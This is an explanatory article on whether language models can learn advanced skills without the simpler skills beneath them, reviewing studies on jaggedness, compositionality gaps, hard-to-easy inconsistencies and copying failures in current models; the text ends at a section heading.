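# Can language models learn advanced skills without the simpler skills beneath them?

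## What a prerequisite skill is, and how one could be missing

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. It learns its abilities by training on very large collections of writing, without a programmer writing rules for each task, and it does not always acquire them in the order people do. For example, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that the AI company OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. But three months earlier, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether three leading models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could copy strings of characters exactly, and all three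 failed on a substantial share of the strings.

One explanation is that a model can learn an advanced skill without the simpler skills beneath it. Another is that the model has the simpler skill, but the skill is limited, unreliable or hard to call on. A single mistake rarely shows which explanation is right. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which according to Retraction Watch invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. The error may have been a slip of the kind that trained mathematicians also make, so it does not show that the model lacks the rules for handling signs. The copying tests used other models, but *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports a contrast within one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could write code for complex fluid simulations, but gave the wrong answer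 when asked whether the string 11000 holds an even or an odd number of ones.

### How language models work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Separate software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, so the model does not directly receive the letters inside a token. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

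Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position draws information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. Another component, the positional encoding, supplies each token's position in the text.

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The text need not be ordered from simple to advanced, so a page of algebraic geometry can come before a page of times tables. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. The score often depends only on the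 final answer.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so a long chain gives the network more rounds of computation and a written record of intermediate results. A model that has to answer immediately gets only one pass through its layers for each token of the answer. The same model can score very differently with and without a chain of thought, so it is important to know which condition a researcher used.

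### Uneven abilities

This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) apply the term to models that reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. To measure it, they propose subtracting the human average from the model's score on each task and dividing by the human standard deviation. This gives the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average, which they suggest capping at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these numbers across tasks, so a model that beats the human average by the same number of standard deviations on every task scores 0.

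Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME, a mathematics competition, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. Its index is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages on the same tasks, so its index is lower, at 0.91. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two standardized scores. The human baselines also differ, since only the mathematics one comes from competition entrants.

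They also call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People's abilities are uneven too, and a model with the same strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth. A jagged profile therefore doesn't prove that a prerequisite skill is missing. Neither does Moravec's paradox, the older observation that reasoning takes machines less computation than perception. Competition mathematics doesn't include visual puzzles, so a model that does well at the first and badly at the second has an unusual profile but isn't necessarily missing a simpler skill that its mathematics depends on.

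### Three senses of "prerequisite"

To claim that a prerequisite skill is missing, one has to say in what sense the harder skill needs it. In schools, "prerequisite" usually refers to the order of teaching. The educational psychologist Gagné (1968) explained in *Learning Hierarchies* how to work out such an order. One starts with the final task and asks what learners would already have to be able to do to learn it from verbal instructions alone, without practice, then asks the same about each answer. For the task of finding formulas for the sums of number series, this method gave nine subordinate skills. Gagné tested seven learners who could not do the final task, taught each of them whichever of the nine skills they lacked, and then explained the final task without letting them practise it. Six of the seven succeeded, but the sample was small, and two of the seven had all nine skills from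 the start, so the explanation alone may have been enough for them.

Two of the qualifications in that paper matter for machines. First, the subordinate skills were related to the final task psychologically, not logically. For example, learners needed to find a numeral in a table from the letters of its row and column because the lesson set the series out in a table. Second, the hierarchy was not the only route to the final task, and Gagné expected some learners to skip steps or bring in a skill from an unrelated field. A hierarchy is the route most likely to work for a group of learners when a teacher knows only their starting skills. A language model could therefore learn the final task by another route without violating any law of learning.

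A task can also contain a simpler task by construction. The clearest cases are composite tasks, which chain simpler tasks together, such as changing "run" to "running" and then capitalizing every letter. The correct final answer depends on the correct answer to each part, whether a person or a model does the task.

In one sense, a prerequisite is a simpler operation that a model uses to do a harder task, so that disabling the operation would make the model fail at that task. Gagné compared the skills in a hierarchy to the subroutines of a computer program, and this definition applies his comparison to language models almost literally. The order in which skills are taught and the make-up of the task don't determine which operations a given model uses.

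Long multiplication shows how much the three can differ. Schools teach single-digit products, carrying and column addition first. To multiply 34 × 29, the written method then uses these skills to work out 34 × 9 = 306 and 34 × 20 = 680, and to add the results to get 986. If the task is to show this working, it includes those steps by definition. If the task is only to give the product, it doesn't, because 34 × 30 − 34 also gives 986 without using either partial product. A network might instead have stored the answer from its training text, or it might compute the last digit exactly and the size of the number roughly.

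Sato looked for signs of the written method in Qwen2.5, a family of seven models that differ mainly in size, by asking each model for the products from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99. Sato then measured each model's zero-error horizon, the largest number n for which it gets every product of numbers up to n right. The horizon was 20 for the model with 1.5 billion weights. It got every product up to 20 × 20 right, including 19 × 17, but answered 42 for 1 × 21, which would be very unlikely if it were carrying out the written method.

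Sato sees a shift from memorising towards calculating as the models in the family get larger. The smallest model was somewhat more likely to be correct on products that appear often in a large collection of web text (a rank correlation of 0.27), but the largest showed almost no such link (0.04). The largest model's wrong answers were also more often off by a multiple of ten no greater than 100 (90%, against 58% for the smallest), as a person's might be after a faulty carry. Sato's interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A correlation of 0.27 is weak even for the smallest model, where memorising should dominate, and an error that is a multiple of ten shows only that the last digit was right. A network that computed the last digit exactly and estimated the rest would produce the same pattern.

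### Testing a whole and its part

The simplest test is to give a model both the harder task and the simpler one and mark each answer right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Every part right | At least one part wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole right** | Fits the view that the whole needs the parts | Hard-to-easy inconsistency |
| **Whole wrong** | Counts towards the compositionality gap | Fits a missing prerequisite, among other causes |

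The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model gets every part right but the whole wrong. For example, a model might turn "run" into "running" and "running" into "RUNNING", but fail to combine the steps and answer "RUNING" when asked to do both at once. Hard-to-easy inconsistency is the opposite case, in which a model solves a harder problem but fails an easier one that the harder one contains or implies. Of the two, only hard-to-easy inconsistency counts against the idea that the harder skill needs the simpler one.

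Education researchers worked with the same four outcomes decades ago. Phillips, in *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences*, explains that a pupil who passes the lower task and fails the higher one reveals a weakness in the teaching, while a pupil who passes the higher and fails the lower contradicts the proposed order. The early measure of whether a hierarchy was valid followed from this:

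P = (both passed + both failed) ÷ (both passed + both failed + higher passed but lower failed)

Researchers accepted a hierarchy if P reached 0.90, but this measure was far too lenient when they applied it to test results alone. Phillips and a colleague gave children in grades 3 to 6 two tests of whole-number addition with the same items, one in the supposed order of the skills and the other in random order. Nearly every adjacent pair reached 0.90 on both tests. Phillips attributed the result to earlier schooling, since children who have already learned most of the material will pass both items in most pairs, whatever the order.

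Suppose two skills are unrelated and a model gets each right 95% of the time. It gets both right in 90.25% of cases, both wrong in 0.25%, and the higher skill right but the lower one wrong in 4.75%. P is then 0.95, which indicates a hierarchy that does not exist. Like those schoolchildren, a pretrained language model has already met nearly everything, so high scores on both tasks are weak evidence of which one depends on the other. The 4.75% of cases would also count as hard-to-easy inconsistencies, although they all come from ordinary unreliability and not from a missing foundation.

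### Five reasons for failing a simple task

A wrong answer on the simpler task can have at least five causes, and only one is that the model never learned the skill. In that case, the model should fail on both short and long inputs, however the question is worded, and with or without a chain of thought. Few studies check all of these conditions. Sato's tests of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion weights, show why the wording needs checking. When asked for 1 × 1, the model answered 2, and Sato suggests that it confused multiplication with addition or did not understand the problem at all. But when the instruction described the model as a calculator and asked it to compute the product, it got everything up to 10 × 10 right.

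So the skill was present, but the first wording did not elicit it. A prompt that leaves no room for working can have the same effect. Sato's main multiplication prompt allowed only the integer as an answer, and a model that fails under that condition might well succeed if it can write out its steps. A model with access to a calculator can also err by working out a small product itself. Models can still fail when they have room to reason. In January 2026, the version of GPT-5.2 that writes a chain of thought still often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

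A model may also have learned a skill only for short or common inputs. Performing correctly on inputs longer than those in training is called length generalisation, and a model without it can seem to lack the skill entirely if it is tested only on long inputs. Copying shows both limits. The accuracy that Wen and colleagues measured dropped further as the strings grew, often to well below 50%. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that models which copy random strings accurately fail on repetitive ones. There is no yes-or-no answer to whether such a model "can copy", because its procedure works over only part of the range a person would expect.

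The way the input is encoded can also make a model fail at a task. When a model is asked how many times a letter occurs in a word, it receives the word as one or more token numbers instead of letters. Someone who has only heard a word spoken has a similar difficulty counting its letters, but could count them if the word were written down. Positional encoding is another possible source of errors, and Wen and colleagues blame it for the copying failures. To tell an encoding problem from a missing skill, a researcher can present the same content in another form, for instance with spaces between the letters, and see whether the errors disappear.

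Finally, a model may have the skill but occasionally slip when using it. Even rare slips matter in long tasks, which give the model many chances to make one. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability of getting 1,000 steps entirely right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A clerk who gets 999 additions in 1,000 right can add, but will make at least one mistake in nearly two out of three ledgers that need 1,000 additions. To get nine in ten of these ledgers right, the clerk would have to cut the error rate to about one in 9,500.

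Repeating a question does not always show whether a language model's error is a slip. Sato set the models to choose the most probable token every time, so the same question should produce the same error. Neighbouring questions are more informative. GPT-5.2 gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 100 too low, but it had correctly answered all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126. A model with no grasp of multiplication would not have got all of those right.

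The formula also assumes that errors neither spread nor get corrected. Either can happen in a chain of thought, because a wrong line stays in the text. A later step may correct it, but Sato notes that in practice a wrong line often leads to more wrong ones.

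## Tests that pair a hard problem with its easier parts

Researchers often test a problem alongside its parts by using questions that chain two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country that contains Mount Rainier National Park?" The first part, or hop, is to name the country (the United States), and the second is to name its capital (Washington, D.C.), so the whole is called a two-hop question. The hops are prerequisites in the sense that the task contains them, but researchers can tell whether the model identifies the country as a step toward naming the capital only by studying the model's internals.

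### What chance alone predicts

Ordinary unreliability alone produces some hard-to-easy inconsistencies, and their expected number is easy to work out. Suppose a model solves 60% of hard problems and 95% of easy ones, and its result on one has no bearing on its result on the other. In 1,000 pairs, one would expect these counts:

| | Easy problem right | Easy problem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard problem right** | 570 | 30 |
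| **Hard problem wrong** | 380 | 20 |

The model solves 600 hard problems and fails the easy partner of 30 of them, or 5%, which is the same as its failure rate on easy problems in general.

The chance of at least one error rises quickly with the number of parts in a problem. If a model gets each of two parts right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets at least one part wrong 36% of the time. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), models assessed the risk of bias in clinical trials, and ten of the questions about each trial depended on answers to earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 98.88% of these questions consistently. If its errors were independent, it would be fully consistent on 0.9888¹⁰, or 89.35%, of the trials. The measured figure was 88.99%, so its answers contained an inconsistency on about one trial in nine.

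If a model needs the simpler skill, it should solve a problem while failing one of its parts less often than chance would predict, because it will mostly solve problems whose parts it can do. Comparing totals also helps. If a model can reach the final answer only by getting every part right, it should not solve more problems than the number for which it answers every part correctly, unless it guesses well or the parts are harder to answer on their own.

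### Parts right, whole wrong

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, have a smaller compositionality gap than models that answer at once, but they don't always close it. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, compared the two types on four tasks with 100 examples each, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. When GPT-4o got every step right separately, it still failed the combined question 49% of the time, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 improved less on its counterpart V3, failing 31% of the time against 41%. All four models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

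Slips alone are unlikely to explain the largest of these gaps. GPT-4o would have to fail each of two steps independently about 29% of the time to produce a gap of 49%, although it had done the same steps correctly in isolation. o4-mini would have to fail each step only about 9% of the time to produce its gap. The prompts may have made the task harder, because they consisted of ten examples of inputs and outputs. A model that saw ten books, each followed by a year, had to infer that the year was the author's year of birth and not, say, the year of publication.

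Press and colleagues, who described the compositionality gap in 2022, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models with ordinary questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They found that greater size alone did not close the gap. In the newer Llama 3 family, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap shrank from 72% at 1 billion weights to 39% at 405 billion, but did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. The gap also depends heavily on the task. The Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights had a gap of 20% on some of Khandelwal and Pavlick's 18 tasks and 100% on others. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the gap in other research also varies across subjects and settings.

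Small models often answer only the first step of a two-step question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with between one and two billion weights got 119 of 120 single-step questions right, but each solved only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions that combined them. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that also points to the second step as the bottleneck.

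A model can answer a part correctly once without knowing it reliably, so some of the apparent gap between the parts and the whole may come from shaky knowledge of the facts. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) addressed this with 390 questions about dates and the order of events, built from 2,490 smaller ones. They counted a case only if the model gave consistent answers about each fact across several wordings and then answered every sub-question correctly. The consistency check removed 15% to 44% of the cases that an ordinary paired test would have accepted. Models still failed the full question in many of the remaining cases.

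How a model was trained affected its ability to combine facts more than how well it knew them. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights had almost the same stability on individual facts, between 88% and 90%. On questions that required only two facts, Qwen3-8B, which was trained by reinforcement learning with checked answers, failed none of 17 cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3, which was trained to imitate written-out reasoning, failed 9 of 19. The samples are small and the models have different origins, so Yu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that combine facts, which cut the failure rate on four-fact questions by 45 to 62 percentage points but changed the stability of individual facts by only 1 to 3 points. Combining facts therefore seems to be a separate skill that a list of facts to recall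 doesn't include.

The same study shows why listing all the parts of a problem is hard. When it had to combine four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of questions about which event came next and 92.9% of questions that required ranking events. Ranking requires sorting as well as recall, so a model can answer every listed sub-question correctly and still lack something the full problem requires. Allowing a chain of thought cut the remaining failures to between a third and a fifth, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out the answer without intermediate steps.

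### Whole right, a part wrong

Finding an advanced skill without its foundations requires counting the cases where a model solves a hard problem but fails one of its easier parts. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) counted such cases for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, on two-hop questions that it had to answer from two documents. When everything was in English, the model failed at least one sub-question in 12% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly. Such failures were more common when languages were mixed. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, the model failed only the first sub-question in 33% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly.

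Even when the model failed the first sub-question, it still used the document that contained the answer. Meng and colleagues deleted parts of the two documents and measured how far the probability of the correct final answer fell. In these cases, the first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect. Distracting documents on similar topics also made the model's answers worse. The model could apparently use information from the first document that it could not state when asked directly, which is more like a skill that is hard to call on than one that is missing.

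Their method came from *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020), which found the mismatch far more often. Tang, Ng and Tung split 1,000 two-hop questions about Wikipedia articles into sub-questions and checked each sub-question by hand. The three specialised question-answering systems they tested got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the cases where they had answered the full question correctly. These figures count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. Under a looser rule that accepts close matches, the range is 38% to 49%.

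One question was in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The system correctly answered 1999, but named the wrong Schwarzenegger film when asked only to identify the film. Tang and colleagues concluded that the systems had learned to match words near the answer. A system can find the year next to the band's name without identifying the film. Meng and colleagues removed questions that their models could answer without all the documents, so the drop to 12% reflects stricter question selection as well as a better model.

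Two later benchmarks extended the comparison to other subjects. *We-Math* (Qiao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used mathematics problems with pictures. Experts broke each of its 360 two-step and 165 three-step problems into one-step problems. Qiao, Tan and colleagues called it "rote memorization" when a model solved the whole problem but failed a step. By their strict rule, this applied to 34.16% of the problems that GPT-4o solved. Because models' answers are unstable, they also applied a looser rule, which for two-step problems counts only cases where the model failed both steps. GPT-4o's rate then fell to 1.07%, or 3 of 281 problems.

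Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built a benchmark called ConsisEval from pairs in which the easy problem takes only some of the steps of the hard one. For example, the easy problem asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one adds two windows per bedroom and asks for the number of windows. There are 298 such pairs in mathematics, 164 in programming and 270 in following instructions. The consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy problem given that it solved the hard one:

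consistency score = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) ÷ Σ P(hard)

Each probability comes from sampling a model's answers repeatedly, and the sums run over all pairs. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 models, at 92.2%, so when it solved a hard problem, it failed the paired easy one about 8% of the time. A model that solved each easy problem in 92.2% of attempts would get the same score, even though it had the skill to solve all of them.

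The last column of the table gives the chance baseline, based on the studies' published counts. It shows the share of all problems on which the model failed at least one part, whether or not it solved the whole problem. If solving the whole problem were unrelated to solving its parts, the last two columns would be equal.

| Study and model | Wholes solved | All parts right | Failed part, among solved wholes | Failed part, among all wholes |
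|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, DFGN | 58.1% | 27.9% | 60.4% | 72.1% |
| Same study, DecompRC | 63.1% | 34.3% | 50.4% | 65.7% |
| Same study, CogQA | 53.2% | 30.3% | 49.8% | 69.7% |
| Qiao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 50.5% | 34.2% | 49.5% |
| Same study, G-LLaVA-13B | 31.2% | 8.8% | 86.6% | 91.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, programming | 80.8% | 85.5% | 11.9% | 14.5% |
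| Same study and model, instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 8.2% | 15.8% |
| Same study and model, mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

In every row, failed parts are less common among solved hard problems than among all hard problems. Even GPT-4o's "rote memorization" rate of 34% is below the 49.5% expected if results on hard problems and their parts were unrelated. But the link between solving a problem and solving its parts is often weak. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo scored only about a third of the way from the chance baseline to the best score Yang and colleagues estimate is possible for a model of its ability.

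The systems that Tang and colleagues tested, and G-LLaVA-13B, also solved the whole problem far more often than they got all of its parts right. Shortcuts can explain this, as in the Guns N' Roses example, but ordinary mistakes on the parts cannot easily do so. In the mathematics benchmark, guessing can also explain it, because every problem was multiple choice. LLaVA-1.6-7B, one of the weakest models on that benchmark, solved 19% of the composite problems, about what random guessing among five options would give, and 89% of those successes counted as rote memorization.

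Yang and colleagues also examined individual math problems where GPT-4 did better on the hard version than on the easy one. In one case, it reached the right answer but then took an unnecessary extra step because of a redundant detail. In others, it used Thursday's figure instead of Tuesday's or started counting from day 1 instead of day 0. These are misreadings and slips, and none suggests that the model had never learned the operation. The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of easy and hard problems. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems and was highest at 80%, so training mainly on hard problems did not make this model worse at easy problems relative to hard ones.

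The easier parts can also be background knowledge rather than steps in a calculation. In *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2024) started with 91 complex science and mathematics questions and used GPT-4 Turbo to derive 1,480 simpler ones about the facts and procedures behind them. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the models' answers from 1 to 5. For each simpler question, "backward discrepancy" is the average grade on the harder questions that build on it, minus the grade on the question itself, divided by 4, with negative values counted as zero. The average was 0.134 for the weakest model, LLaMA 2 7B Chat. For the strongest, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct, it was 0.044, or less than a fifth of a point on the grading scale.

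Part of that discrepancy comes from the way it is measured. Random variation in the grades raises some differences and lowers others, but the measure counts only the positive ones, so even a model that was equally good at every question would have a discrepancy above zero. The measure also includes only questions whose harder neighbours had an average grade above 4, which favours cases where the harder questions got high grades by chance.

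In one case, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct recalled a complex formula correctly but failed to apply it. In another, two models explained well why continued fractions matter in the mathematics of tangles, but could not describe how to construct the tangle for a given number. People can also explain why a technique matters without being able to carry it out, so the "harder" question in such cases may not require the easier skill.

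### Easy problems on models with high scores

Some studies compare easy and hard problems without requiring the easy ones to be parts of the hard ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They rated each problem from 0 to 100 by how often people would expect an average person to fail it, and tried 15 wordings for each type of task. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but no family became fully reliable on the easiest problems. No LLaMA model reached 60% at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard problems, although it became nearly perfect on easy science questions. A companion document lists dozens of similar failures in later models,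 including the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, but these are individual examples and do not show how often such failures occur.

The results matter to people who rely on these models, because a model that solves a hard problem may still fail an easy one. They are weaker evidence about prerequisites, because an easier problem is not always part of the harder one. A three-letter anagram is easier than a sixteen-letter one, for example, but solving it is not a step in solving the longer one.

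In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models a family riddle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, since Alice is also his sister. Across several prompts and four choices of numbers, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models stayed below 40%, and some never got it right.

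The numbers in the riddle should not affect its difficulty, but they greatly affected the results. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4 almost always failed when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always succeeded when she had four brothers and one sister. GPT-4 attempted each variant 60 times, so luck cannot explain the difference.

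The researchers also asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in the family. Models that nearly always failed the riddle did well on these simpler questions, and the large differences between variants mostly disappeared. So the models could handle family relations, add small numbers and recognise that Alice is a girl. The control questions don't separately test the step of counting Alice among her brother's sisters. But if GPT-4 used reasoning to solve the variant it nearly always got right, it must have managed that step there, and Nezhurina and colleagues found correct reasoning behind the better models' right answers. The riddle is therefore mainly an example of a compositionality gap, in a model whose ability to solve the problem depends on irrelevant details.

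Reasoning models did better, but high exam scores did not reliably predict success on the riddle. In a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 was right 58.8% of the time, but scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME competition. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output scored 72.6% on the same competition and only 0.3% on the riddle. Another model of the same size, s1.1-32B, scored lower on the competition (64.7%) but higher on the riddle (69.8%). On average over three versions of the riddle, o3-mini and o1-preview were right more than 70% of the time, and their scores varied little between variants. These results show that exams cannot replace tests of simple reasoning, but they do not show that a model solved competition problems without the prerequisite skills, because those problems do not contain the riddle.

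### From a mixed outcome to a missing skill

A model that solves a hard problem but fails one of its easier parts may have memorised the answer to the whole problem, in which case it lacks the advanced skill and may lack the simpler one too. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) points out that even tests that filter out obvious shortcuts often leave open whether two facts occurred together in the training text. A model that has read "the capital of Hamlet's country is Copenhagen" can repeat it without combining any facts.

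The Alice riddle suggests how much exposure to a problem in training can raise a model's score on it. Nezhurina and colleagues published the riddle in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved almost every variant of it. But the model failed badly on a closely related, then unpublished version that included Bob as well as Alice. The researchers suspect that the original had leaked into the training data. To test whether leakage could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the riddle. Its scores on most variants rose from near zero to nearly perfect, but it still did poorly on the version with Bob.

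Memorisation can cause failures on easy problems, too. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested models on trivial versions of famous puzzles. Even reasoning models often failed them, although they could solve problems that required the same logic but were described differently. These models therefore had the skill but did not apply it when the wording was familiar.

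A question about a part can also change meaning when asked alone. In *Operadic consistency* (2026), a model correctly answered that the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides belongs to Greek mythology, and it identified the birthplace as Sicyon. But when asked separately what Sicyon is a part of, it named the region of Corinthia, which is a reasonable answer. A paired test would count this as a failed part, although the fault is in how the researcher split the question. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar sensitivity to wording in arithmetic, where a model may fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

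Sampling also adds noise, since most models can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Asking once cannot distinguish a model that fails a part every time from one that fails it one time in ten. ConsisEval samples answers repeatedly, and Yu and colleagues repeat questions in different wordings. Both methods address this problem, but each study deals with only some of the other possible explanations for its results. ConsisEval draws its easy problems from public datasets that models may have seen, and Yu and colleagues count only cases in which the model gets the parts right.

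A convincing case would need a model that consistently fails one part of a problem, over many attempts and wordings, but still solves new problems that contain that part. By count, the systems in Tang and colleagues' study come closest. They solved up to twice as many whole problems as complete sets of parts. But their apparent two-step reasoning was largely word matching, so the advanced skill was as doubtful as the simple one.

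## Copying and counting in current models

Copying a string and counting its characters require no knowledge of the world, so they are good tests of whether a simple skill is missing. Current models copy and count correctly up to a limit that depends on the input's length and how much of it repeats.

### Where copying breaks down

Wen and colleagues ran their copying tests from 11 to 14 June 2026 on five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. They deliberately chose strings with many repeated passages.

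In one task, the models had to copy strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols made from only two symbols. Some strings were about 95% a's, with an occasional b. Others came from a rule that starts with one symbol and then repeatedly writes the whole string twice, with a random symbol in between. For example, starting from 0 with the random symbols 1, 1 and 0 gives 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010. Every symbol was a single token for the model that had to copy it, so merging several symbols into one token cannot explain the failures.

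In the other task, the models had to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated numbers into a Python list, which a program can read. The numbers imitated measurements of signals such as a pendulum's swing and repeated every 2 to 10 values. This task is closer to real work, because AI agents often have to move a user's data into a program unchanged. The models were scored only on whether they reproduced all the numbers in the right order, regardless of formatting.

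All five models often failed, and they did worse on longer strings. A longer string gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of a faulty procedure.

However, slips at a constant rate cannot explain the effect of repetition. Wen and colleagues took a random block of 4 to 10 letters, each an a or a b, and repeated it until the string had 1,000 letters. They then switched each letter to the other one with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. With ten-letter blocks, a probability of 2% leaves about 82% of the blocks intact, and a probability of 10% leaves about 35%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied more accurately when the random changes left fewer blocks intact. Every string had the same length, so slips at a constant rate would have made them all equally hard to copy.

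In October 2026, Guo, Yang and colleagues reported a similar contrast with ordinary letters in *Copying Under Repetition*. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters to copy. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but with long runs of one letter they sometimes continued far past the end or stopped too early. Qwen3.5 made both errors on strings of 300 identical letters. It also gave an empty answer to 69 of the 250 strings made of one repeated letter and 43 of the 250 made of long blocks, but to none of the 250 random strings.

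Most of the models were tested with little or no reasoning. Wen and colleagues turned reasoning off for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus and set it to low for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Guo and colleagues set it no higher than medium. Both studies also used models available by June 2026, so the results don't show how well the stronger models released since then can copy.

### Copying by matching context

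Two obvious ways to copy a string are by position and by context. Copying by position means keeping track of the current place in the original and writing the next symbol. Copying by context means taking the last few symbols written, finding them in the original and writing what follows. Transformers can copy by context with an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and repeats what followed it.

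Copying by context works only where the context is unique. Suppose a model matches the last three letters and has to copy "abacabad":

1. The model has written "aba" and needs the fourth letter.
2. It looks for "aba" in the original and finds it twice, at letters 1 to 3 and at letters 5 to 7.
3. The letter after the first "aba" is c, and the letter after the second is d. The three letters it matched don't settle which one comes next.

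If the model chooses d, it writes "abad", omitting half the string. If it chooses c, it continues correctly to "abacaba", where it must choose between c and d again. If it chooses c again, it returns to the middle of the string and repeats part of it. Wrong choices can therefore produce both errors that Guo and colleagues observed, stopping early and running on.

A longer context can help. A model that matches four letters can continue correctly after "abacaba", because "caba" occurs only once. But in a string of identical letters, every context looks the same unless it reaches back to the start.

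Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, worked out how long the context has to be. They proved that a transformer with only two layers can copy by matching contexts of n tokens, as long as no run of n tokens occurs twice. In a random string of length L from an alphabet of D symbols, the chance of such a repeat is small if n is large enough:

probability that a run of n symbols occurs twice < L² ÷ Dⁿ

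For 1,000 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet, a context of eight letters lowers this bound to about 0.0005%. With only two symbols, it takes a context of 27 symbols to lower the bound below 1%. The formula assumes random strings, and strings with deliberate repetition are harder still.

The proof shows only that a transformer could copy in this way. Jelassi and colleagues tested whether a trained one does. They trained a model of about 160 million weights to copy random strings, then gave it strings in which one passage occurred twice. Its accuracy began to drop only when the repeated passage reached five tokens. A simple program that matched contexts of five tokens had about the same accuracy, which is good evidence that the model copied by matching contexts.

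Copying by context is among the first skills to appear in training. It is enough for most ordinary text, because a run of several words seldom occurs twice with different continuations. Pretrained models also benefit from the predictability of language. Jelassi and colleagues found that these models copied natural passages more accurately than the same words in random order.

### Why models don't simply copy by position

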